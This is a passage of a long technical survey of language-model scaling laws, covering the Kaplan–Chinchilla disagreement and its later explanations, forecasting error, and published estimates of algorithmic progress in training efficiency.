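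A model slightly off the best size has only slightly more loss. With the same exponents, a model of twice or half the best size has 3 percent more reducible loss, which a developer could make up with 19 percent more compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own fits that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most 20 percent more compute. Such small differences make the best size hard to measure. For a model like Chinchilla, 3 percent of the reducible loss is about 0.005, which noise can easily hide.

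### Models trained on more data than the curve recommends

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would give the lowest loss for the same training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, using 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes and found roughly parallel lines for different ratios of tokens to parameters, from 20 to 640.

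The basic formula explains this. If the ratio of D to N is fixed, both grow as the square root of compute. When α and β are equal, the reducible loss falls as C^(−α/2) at every ratio, and the ratio affects only the height of the line. Gadre and colleagues used fits to small runs to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, using 300 times less compute than training that model required. A developer who always trains past the recommended point can therefore still forecast the next model's loss, as long as the ratio stays the same or the fit accounts for changes in it.

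Pooling runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters can give the wrong slope if the ratio is related to compute. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, training on 32 times the best number of tokens per parameter raises the reducible loss by about 20 percent at equal compute. Suppose a small run has that ratio and a run with a hundred times the compute has the best ratio. The line through the two has an exponent of −0.22 instead of −0.18, because the slope includes the effect of the better ratio as well as the effect of more compute.

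### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says this advice influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but their developers used about the same amount of text or slightly less.

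Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a contradiction in their results. The amount of text they recommended grew so slowly with compute that the loss predicted by their compute curve would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text, according to their data curve. They estimated that the two curves would cross at about 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down there or earlier. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the best performance such models could reach. Chinchilla's training compute, two years later, was close to the estimated crossing.

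Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each with an exponent near 0.50. For a thousandfold increase in compute, that means 32 times as many parameters, against 155 times under the earlier law. They reached this result in three ways:

- They trained each model size with four different planned lengths, recorded the loss throughout, and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The exponent for parameters was 0.50. Every selected point came from the last 15 percent of a run, so real runs touched the curve only near their ends.
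- They compared the final losses of models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, which gave 0.49.
- They fitted the basic loss formula to the final losses, which gave 0.46.

They then tested the advice directly by training two models, each with a budget of 10^21 operations. One had approximately the 4.7 billion parameters that the earlier law gave as optimal, and the other had approximately the 2.9 billion that theirs gave. The smaller model reached a lower loss. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU test against Gopher's 60.0 percent. Part of that lead may come from other changes, including a better optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters).

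These tests are good evidence that developers had been training models too large for their compute budgets. They are weaker evidence about the exponent, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at the largest scale. The curve they found also bent slightly, so lines fitted to its first, middle and final thirds differed. They inferred that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than the curve predicted.

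The 0.46 from the third method was an error. Its reported range, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it excluded the results of the other two methods. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies 0.51, which agrees with the other two methods. It also changes the exponent of the lowest-loss curve from −0.155 to −0.178.

### What caused the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues had made short training look worse than it is by using losses measured partway through a learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues raised it over the first 3,000 updates (warmup), then lowered it gradually until update 250,000. Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss, so a loss recorded partway is higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point.

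Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and others in more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two datasets. They began with settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and changed them one after another. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters after each change.

| Setting | OpenWebText2 data | RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
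| Close to the original settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The learning-rate schedule had little effect on the exponent. Matching it to each run's length moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final row agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues even though its learning rate never falls after warmup. Under the original schedule, the best runs at these budgets ended before the learning rate had fallen by 1.5 percent, so they all missed the benefit of lowering it. Lowering it helps a lot, but apparently by about the same amount for models of different sizes at a given budget, so it hardly changes which size is best.

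Uncounted parameters made the largest difference. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which turns numbers into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters in both out of their counts because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single line. But in Porian and colleagues' models, leaving out the last layer understated the compute by about 10 percent for the largest model and 90 percent for the smallest.

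Pearce and Song show how this changes the exponent. They approximate the total number of parameters as N + 47,491·N^(1/3), where N excludes the embeddings. When N grows 100-fold, from 100,000 to 10 million, the total grows only 8.8-fold, from 2.3 million to about 20 million. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the total, compute calculated from N grows 880-fold, and the apparent exponent is log 100/log 880, or 0.68. The exponent for total parameters and total compute is 0.50.

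Pearce and Song also confirmed the effect on real but very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. For the smallest models, this was at least as much text as the whole run should have used. They performed well only after training past the warmup, so small compute budgets appeared to need a lot of text, and the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute. Kaplan and colleagues also used about 524,000 tokens per update at every model size. At that rate, the best runs for small budgets last only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Tuning the number of tokens per update and the learning rate for each model size removed most of the remaining gap.

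The size of each step in the table depends partly on the order of the corrections. Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to uncounted parameters and small models, and do not identify the warmup problem. The two analyses are compatible because they explain different versions of the old exponent. Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which became 0.73 after they adjusted for the number of tokens per update. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but kept the other two errors, they got 0.717.

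All three errors changed the slope because they affected small models more than large ones. An error that affected all runs equally would have changed only the level of the curve. The wrong lines also fitted closely, with the power law accounting for more than 99 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the best size in every row of the table. Choosing model sizes in advance, as all these researchers did, does not prevent such errors if the training settings suit some sizes better than others.

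### Why the exponents for loss differ

The two groups' exponents for how quickly loss falls with compute also differ, but they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues reported −0.057 for the total loss, less than a third the size of the −0.178 that the refitted formula gives for the reducible part alone.

Pearce and Song used the refitted formula to generate artificial losses for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had trained. They then left embeddings out of the parameter counts, fitted a power law without a floor, and got an exponent of −0.069. So Kaplan and colleagues' runs may have behaved much like Hoffmann and colleagues', and most of the apparent difference may have come from the formula, the way parameters were counted and the range of model sizes.

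The choice of formula matters more when forecasting than when fitting the original data. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, a power law with an exponent of −0.057 predicts a loss of 1.73 after a tenfold increase in compute. That is below 1.82, the refitted estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach. The formula that includes this floor predicts 1.92.

Adding a floor creates another difficulty, because the fitted floor and exponent depend on each other. A higher floor leaves less of the loss reducible, so the same fall in total loss is a larger proportional fall in the reducible part. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to their best-tuned runs and found an exponent of about −0.1. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between −0.1 and −0.178 reflects a real difference in how the models improve. Their curve still predicted the loss of one further run, which had a larger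 budget than the runs used to fit it.

### Random starting points, checkpoints and borrowed constants

Two runs with the same settings can end with different losses because training starts from random parameters, which are determined by a number called the seed. Kaplan and colleagues found differences of about 0.05 in loss between runs of a model with 3 million parameters, and experiments on larger models suggested that the variation stays roughly the same size.

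In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) gathered losses from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each test they set aside the largest models in a family, fitted the basic formula to others, and compared its predictions with the large models' losses. They concluded that an average error of 4 percent is about the best forecasters can expect, because earlier studies had reported that the random seed can change the loss by up to about 4 percent.

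An average error of 4 percent is small enough for many decisions, since the published comparisons surveyed mostly reported differences of 4 to 50 percent between training methods. Assuming that a large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 percent. But 4 percent of Chinchilla's loss is 0.08, and the refitted formula predicts a gain of only 0.05 from ten times the compute, so an error that large could hide the gain. Differences between seeds can be smaller than 4 percent, and one developer's carefully tuned runs may be much easier to predict than a mixed collection.

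Choshen and colleagues also found that including checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, greatly improved the predictions, although Hoffmann and colleagues' warning about mid-schedule losses would suggest leaving them out. The fit had to exclude the first 10 billion tokens, when losses are erratic. For some models, such as Meta's OPT and the Pythia family, dropping that early stretch cut the error from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

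Despite the improvement, a hundred checkpoints from one run contain much less information than a hundred separate runs, because they share a seed. The number of parameters is also fixed within a run, so its checkpoints carry information about the data term but not about how loss changes with size. When the learning rate falls late in training, the fit attributes the resulting drop in loss to the extra data. The same problem arises with wages in growing cities. The results suggest that, at errors of several percent, the gain from more points usually outweighs these biases.

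Several small models are sometimes more useful than one large model because one unlucky seed can spoil a fit. Choshen and colleagues recommend training at least five, of different sizes. With enough money, a developer can instead train the intended model on about 30 percent of its data and extrapolate from that partial run. The number of parameters stays the same, so the developer needs only the data term to make the forecast.

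The fitted constants, including the exponents for parameters and data, differed widely between families, but constants from one family often worked in another. Choshen and colleagues took the size term from earlier research and estimated the rest from a single model in the new family. For OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family, checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of one with 7 billion to within 1 percent. For the OPT model with 175 billion parameters, the error was 37 percent when the prediction was based on a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25 percent with 13 billion and 15 percent with 30 billion.

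Across families, log A rises almost linearly with α, which may explain both results. The logarithm of the size term is log A − α·log N, so we would expect this pattern if the families had similar size terms at some typical N but different slopes around it. Borrowed constants would then work well near that size and worse farther from it. Some of the differences in α would also be estimation errors, since a fit can raise α and A together with little effect on how well it matches the observed losses.

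In MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, Andreas says the variability across model families was greater than expected. Choshen rejects the idea that small models are fundamentally different from large ones, because fits to large models also predicted the losses of small ones.

### Runs with the same shape

Training runs resemble one another more closely if each model's size and amount of data are well matched. The basic formula predicts this. Take any run that ends at its point of contact with the lowest-loss curve, and let s be the share of its data used so far. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, its reducible loss relative to the final value is

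0.514 + 0.486·s^(−0.37)

The number of parameters does not appear, so small and large models should trace the same curve once we divide compute and reducible loss by their final values.

Shikai Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that real loss curves collapse onto one shape in this way. When the learning rate fell during training, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the curves of one model trained with different seeds. The collapse failed when the researchers scaled the training settings poorly with model size, so checking for collapse can help detect the kind of error that misled Kaplan and colleagues.

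Large runs of this kind are nearly scaled-up versions of small ones, as Marquis and Barthelemy consider large animals to be. A developer can therefore predict the path of a large run from a small one. Each run follows the common shape, but the pooled lowest-loss curve joins the runs' end points, so it is not the path of any single run.

### How much exponents vary in repeated experiments

Few researchers can afford to repeat a whole scaling study of language models. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) reports repeated studies of cheaper models, which use tables of data to predict outcomes such as whether a customer will leave. In a graduate course, 127 people each followed the same instructions on three of 18 datasets. They trained a new model for each increase in the number of rows, n, and Ding fitted error = a·n^(−b) + c separately to 1,648 of the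 resulting curves.

All participants used the same seed, so identical programs would have given identical exponents. For a given dataset and type of model, the standard deviation of b still averaged 14 percent of its mean over 71 such combinations. The instructions left some choices open, such as how to handle missing values. The spread was below 5 percent in about half of the combinations and at least 30 percent in a seventh, which Ding attributes mostly to programming mistakes. Varying the seed as well would probably increase the total spread.

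Exponents differed more between datasets. For boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, the middle half of the fitted exponents ran from 0.35 to 0.72. Ding also fitted one shared exponent for each type of model, with separate values of a and c for each dataset. For boosting, the shared exponent was 0.555, and the fit accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 99.4 percent with separate exponents.

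This close match is weak evidence that the exponents are equal. When Ding randomly reassigned the exponents among datasets and simulated new data, a shared exponent fitted just as well, because adjusting a and c can compensate for much of the difference. A standard statistical criterion that penalises extra constants still favoured separate exponents. Depending on the type of model, only 32 to 58 percent of the rescaled points lay within a factor of about three of the common line.

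A better test of the shared exponent is to use it to predict a dataset that was left out when estimating it. Ding did this by fitting only a and c to the new dataset. For boosting, random forests (another method based on decision trees) and simple linear models, this typically explained only about one percentage point less of the variance than a fit with the dataset's own exponent. A pooled exponent can therefore be useful for a new case even when exponents differ between cases, provided the new case has enough data to estimate a and c.

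Ding advises against claiming that one model has a larger exponent than another unless the gap is at least about 15 percent. The two published fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, with exponents of −0.155 and −0.178, differ by almost that much. The 14 percent spread may not carry over from tables to language, which are very different. If it did, an exponent of −0.18 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.155 to −0.205, and a thousandfold increase in compute would leave between 34 and 24 percent of the reducible loss.

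## Estimates of algorithmic progress from hundreds of published models

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It includes improvements in training data, model designs and training programs. The direct way to measure it is to train old and new designs side by side at many scales, which is expensive. A cheaper way is to collect the results of published models. Researchers who run their own experiments can keep the training method the same while they vary compute or data, but companies and universities keep changing their methods, so a new model usually differs from an old one in more than size. Analysts therefore use a regression to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

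*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate of this kind. The researchers gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on one of three standard text collections. For 231 of them, they knew the loss, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

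### How the fit separates methods from compute

Ho and colleagues start from the basic loss formula and assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. If t is the number of years since a reference date, a model with N parameters and D training tokens performs like an older one with

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t) parameters and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t) tokens

where g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of progress. The loss is then

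L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The fit leaves out the floor E because the data could not determine it well. A and B differ between the three test collections, while the exponents and rates of progress are the same for all models. Compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the halving time is ln 2/(g_N + g_D).

The regression measures how fast each term of the loss falls per year at constant N and D. The data term falls at a rate of β·g_D, so the researchers divide by β to get g_D. The logarithm of the data term fell by 0.036 a year and β was 0.040, which gives g_D = 0.90. For the size term, the corresponding figures were 0.004 and 0.068, which gives g_N = 0.06. The two rates add up to 0.96, which implies a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the published median.

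By these estimates, nearly all the progress was in the use of data, but neither yearly decline is significantly different from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of the models, a higher estimate for one decline tended to come with a lower estimate for the other. The estimate of total progress is therefore more certain than the estimate of how that progress divides between the two.

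The fit explains about 91 percent of the variance in models left out of it. As in the example of the three labs, a close fit does not guarantee that the formula divides the credit correctly. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also looked directly at models that matched the loss of a well-known older model, and found halving times of 5.9 months for GPT-2's loss, 6.9 for Gopher's and 14.9 for Megatron-LM's.

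Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large. They also say that compute and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### If labs differ in the same year

The formula lets efficiency vary only with the date, so all labs must be equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Anthropic then couldn't have better methods than xAI, and neither could have better methods than a university. As in the three-lab example, such differences bias the fit only if they are related to the amount of data or compute. Whitfill expects that they are, because labs test their methods on a small scale before choosing how much compute to use.

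Whitfill works out the bias for a simplified case in which the data term is the entire loss. Let g be the true yearly rate of progress and s the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. Among models from the same year, let κ (kappa) be the rise in the logarithm of a lab's data efficiency that goes with a rise of 1 in the logarithm of its dataset size. Whitfill's result can be rearranged as

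estimated β = β·(1 + κ)

estimated g = (g + s)/(1 + κ) − s

The regression correctly measures the total yearly fall in loss, β·(g + s), but it can divide this total wrongly between larger datasets and better methods. If labs with better methods use more data (κ > 0), the regression overestimates the benefit of data and underestimates progress. If they use less data (κ < 0), it overestimates progress. The theorem requires 1 + κ to be positive, so that models with more data still tend to have lower loss in a given year.

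To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the actual dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' collection. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 0.45 a year, which halves the data needed every 18 months. When the correlation between efficiency and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, the regression gave an average rate of 0.165, a halving time of 50 months. When the correlation was −0.5, it gave 0.93, a halving time of 9 months. The real fit gave 0.90, so half the reported progress and a moderate negative correlation could have produced the published result. Whitfill cautions that the numbers depend on how much labs are assumed to differ.

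Nobody knows the sign of the real correlation. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. But a company with better methods may be able to release the leading model with less data, which would make it negative.

The test collections give another reason to suspect a negative correlation. Many early models learned only from the training portion of the collection used to test them, which is small but closely resembles the test. Most later models learned from much larger and more general collections. In years when both kinds appeared, the models with less data may have had data that was more useful per token. Ho and colleagues expect this effect to be minor because most of their models are of the later kind. But they cite a case in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters,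 without increasing the total amount, cut its loss on Wikipedia articles from 2.11 to 1.72.

### A data exponent of 0.04 or 0.37

Whitfill also uses real data to roughly estimate the bias. The pooled fit has a data exponent of 0.04, while experiments with a fixed method give about 0.37. The rate of progress is the yearly decline divided by this exponent, so using 0.37 would lower the estimated rate for data about ninefold, from 0.90 to 0.10. The data needed would then halve every seven years instead of every nine months.

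Whitfill attributes the experimental value of 0.37 to both Hoffmann and colleagues and Besiroglu and colleagues, but Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.28. Only the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which corrected that figure, gives 0.37. With 0.28, the factor would be seven.

A larger problem is that the shortcut changes the exponent but keeps the yearly decline of 0.036, even though selection bias distorts both under Whitfill's own theorem. An exponent that falls from 0.37 to 0.04 requires κ = −0.89. The simulation results imply that datasets in the collection grew about 2.6-fold a year, so s is about 0.95. With these values, the formula gives a true g of about −0.75, which would mean that models' data efficiency roughly halved each year. That is implausible, so something other than selection must explain much of the gap.

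The missing floor is a likely candidate, since it also helped make Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for loss so small. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens has a loss of 3.44, of which the data term is 0.82. Ten percent more data cuts that term by 3.4 percent but the total loss by only 0.8 percent, an exponent of about 0.09. For Chinchilla itself, the exponent is 0.015. A fit without a floor could therefore produce a small exponent even if all labs were equally efficient.

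Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents. But they also say that their data determine the floor poorly, so that test is not decisive. They think the range of models matters more. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, where the curves of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes despite their different exponents.

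Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass argument and says the studies could differ for many other reasons. The general objection still holds, and Anson Ho has accepted it. He called the assumption of equal efficiency "clearly false" and the objection potentially devastating in a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

Whitfill suggests that researchers either run experiments in which they assign the compute or the method, or look for events that change a lab's compute without changing its methods, as a late delivery of chips might. A lab can also track its own loss on one fixed dataset, as OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) does. This removes differences between labs, but compute still grows as methods improve.

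### Testing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find out which innovations could add up to a 22,000-fold gain. Today's language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each token can draw directly on the tokens before it. The leading design before that was the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read.

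They first trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Modern normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, had the largest effect, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for a better optimiser, 1.44 for a newer way of representing word order and 1.17 for a newer activation function (the formula applied to each unit's output). The compute needed differed by less than 5 percent between learning-rate schedules.

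Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. Multiplication predicted that reverting four components at once would raise the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than it did in its original design.

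They then included estimates from other studies for innovations that are hard to test in small models. These were a factor of 3 for better data, about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The total is a factor of 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### A steeper slope for transformers

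A single factor fully describes an innovation's compute savings only if the innovation saves the same proportion at every scale. To test whether the proportion stays constant, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of various sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters, and transformers of up to 29 million. For each design, they subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute from 10^16 operations upward. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for transformers with older components and −0.093 for modern transformers.

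The newer components therefore hardly changed the slope, but the move from LSTMs to transformers did. If a modern transformer trained with compute C and an LSTM trained with compute C′ reach the same loss, then

C′ ∝ C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

The LSTM needs C′/C times as much compute as the transformer, and this ratio grows as C^0.39, so it more than doubles each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. Within the experiments, the ratio was 7.9 when the loss was 3.4 above the floor and 29 when it was 2.5 above.

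The pooled fit could not have shown this, because it used the same exponents for transformers as for other designs. Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer's separate effect as a fixed percentage reduction in loss. They calculated that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6.6 at 10^22 operations and 7.2 at 10^25.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale they estimate three gains:

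- a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers that divide compute between parameters and data as Kaplan and colleagues advised
- a factor of 3.7 from the later correction of that advice
- a factor of 2.6 from innovations that they treat as equally useful at every scale, mostly mixture-of-experts models

The product is about 3,360, and the first two gains account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 could come from better data, innovations they did not test or errors in the exponents.

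The total differs between versions of the paper. It is 3,360 in the current version, which is also the source of the other results described here. It is 6,930 in Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It was more than 20,000 in an earlier version, partly because that version extended the lines to about 10^23 operations.

Such changes are unsurprising because the largest experiments used only about 10^17 operations, and the 2023 estimate extends the lines roughly a hundred-thousandfold. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the losses at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each exponent to within about 0.001, but that margin excludes errors from poor training settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers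 and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM line steeper.

The factor of 3.7 is also too high if the refitted Chinchilla formula is right, because Gundlach and colleagues used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. The refitted constants give about 2.4, which would lower the total from 3,360 to about 2,100. This correction matters much less than the uncertainty in the slopes.

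### Progress that comes from scaling up

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses an example to show how an advantage that grows with scale can look like a series of new algorithmic improvements. Suppose the field switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except scale. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 models as at the scale of 2018 models, an analysis that uses LSTMs as the baseline will find a tenfold gain in efficiency after 2018, even though the methods did not improve in those years.

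Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. They remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. Both rates are correct, but the first reflects how much compute an LSTM would need to match each new model, while the second reflects whether the newest models use better methods than the ones just before them.

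The share of the 8-month halving time that comes from this effect is less certain. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted left-out models about as well as the preferred formula did. They also fitted the non-transformer models separately, but this does not settle the question. The central estimate was again close to 9 months, which might suggest that progress was just as fast without the change of slope, but the 95 percent interval included zero progress.

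Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate progress at a fixed scale. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute (a halving time of about 7 months) and 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations (about 13 months). Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the single move to transformers, so one would not expect it to continue.

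Other innovations may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2. The two estimates differ too much to give a reliable slope, but they suggest that some innovations since the transformer have also been scale-dependent.

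The pooled trend can still be useful for forecasting a field in which compute keeps growing at its old rate, because the advantage of new designs grows there too. It is a poor guide to progress at a lab with a fixed budget. It would also exaggerate how quickly better methods could make up for a legal limit on the size of training runs, which Forethought gives as one reason the question matters for policy.

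### How much of the progress is better data

The definition of algorithmic progress includes better data, and Ho and colleagues say their fit cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues that data explain most of the measured gains. Model designs changed little between 2022 and 2024, while developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models.

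Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim with a controlled experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they measured performance with ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

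Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, much less than the 2.8 a year in the pooled fit. Over six years, the combined gain is a factor of 15, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The comparison starts after the move to transformers, so it leaves out the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Patel and Han also warn that their models are small. Some changes to model design help mainly at larger scales, while careful filtering may help large models less than small ones. The balance between data and design could therefore differ at the frontier.

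Training on the output of other models creates a further problem for pooled estimates. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the earlier model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT. If distillation becomes more common over time, a regression that counts only the small model's compute will overstate how much methods have improved.

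### Estimating the compute slope inside model families

A way to reduce the confusion between labs and years is to measure the benefit of compute only among models made with the same method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with benchmark scores instead of losses. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so the researchers first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that

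score = σ(a·(c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for single tokens. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Models that took some of the same benchmarks link the rest together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same one. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

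The second step relates capability to training compute F:

c = k·ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of compute, and b measures the quality of the method and data. Models in a family trained with the same recipe should have the same b, so the slope of a line fitted to the family gives k. Ho, Denain and colleagues then use that k to calculate b for the most capable models of each period, and find how much b rises per year. If b rises by Δb each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) each year.

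Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta and each with four models.

| Family | Slope k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The average slope of 0.168 gives a 6-fold fall per year. The estimate is very sensitive to k because a smaller k raises it in two ways. Better methods must then explain more of the frontier's yearly gain, and each unit of that gain is equivalent to more compute. The Llama 3.1 slope is a third lower than the LLaMA slope, so it gives an estimate about four times as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The intervals in the table treat each family's k as exact, so the real uncertainty is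 wider.

Estimating k from slopes within families removes the bias that Whitfill describes, but Meta's slopes may not apply to other developers, whose models make up much of the frontier. If every model in a family is trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones use more compute only because they have more parameters. The slope could differ for a developer that increases both parameters and text. The method also uses one k for all years, so it cannot detect innovations like the transformer that change the slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lack the data to test it.

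They also tried an ordinary regression, which gave a 20-fold fall per year, with an interval of 7 to 40. This central estimate is more than three times the one based on slopes within families, but the ranges overlap too much to conclude that the two methods disagree.

### Epoch AI's assessment of the estimates

In the 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI compares these results with other estimates from published models. For training before fine-tuning, the central estimates range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their uncertainty intervals together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The 2024 study's central estimate is still about 3-fold, but its interval, recalculated with updated data, is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Whitfill also found a bug in that study's code, but it did not change the results much.

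Some of the highest estimates come from tracking the least compute that any model used to reach a given level of capability. With few models, a difference between two companies can look like a trend over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress implies a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Comparing models from one company gives a much lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, and the relation between compute and scores among OpenAI's models implies a 2-fold to 5-fold gain per year.

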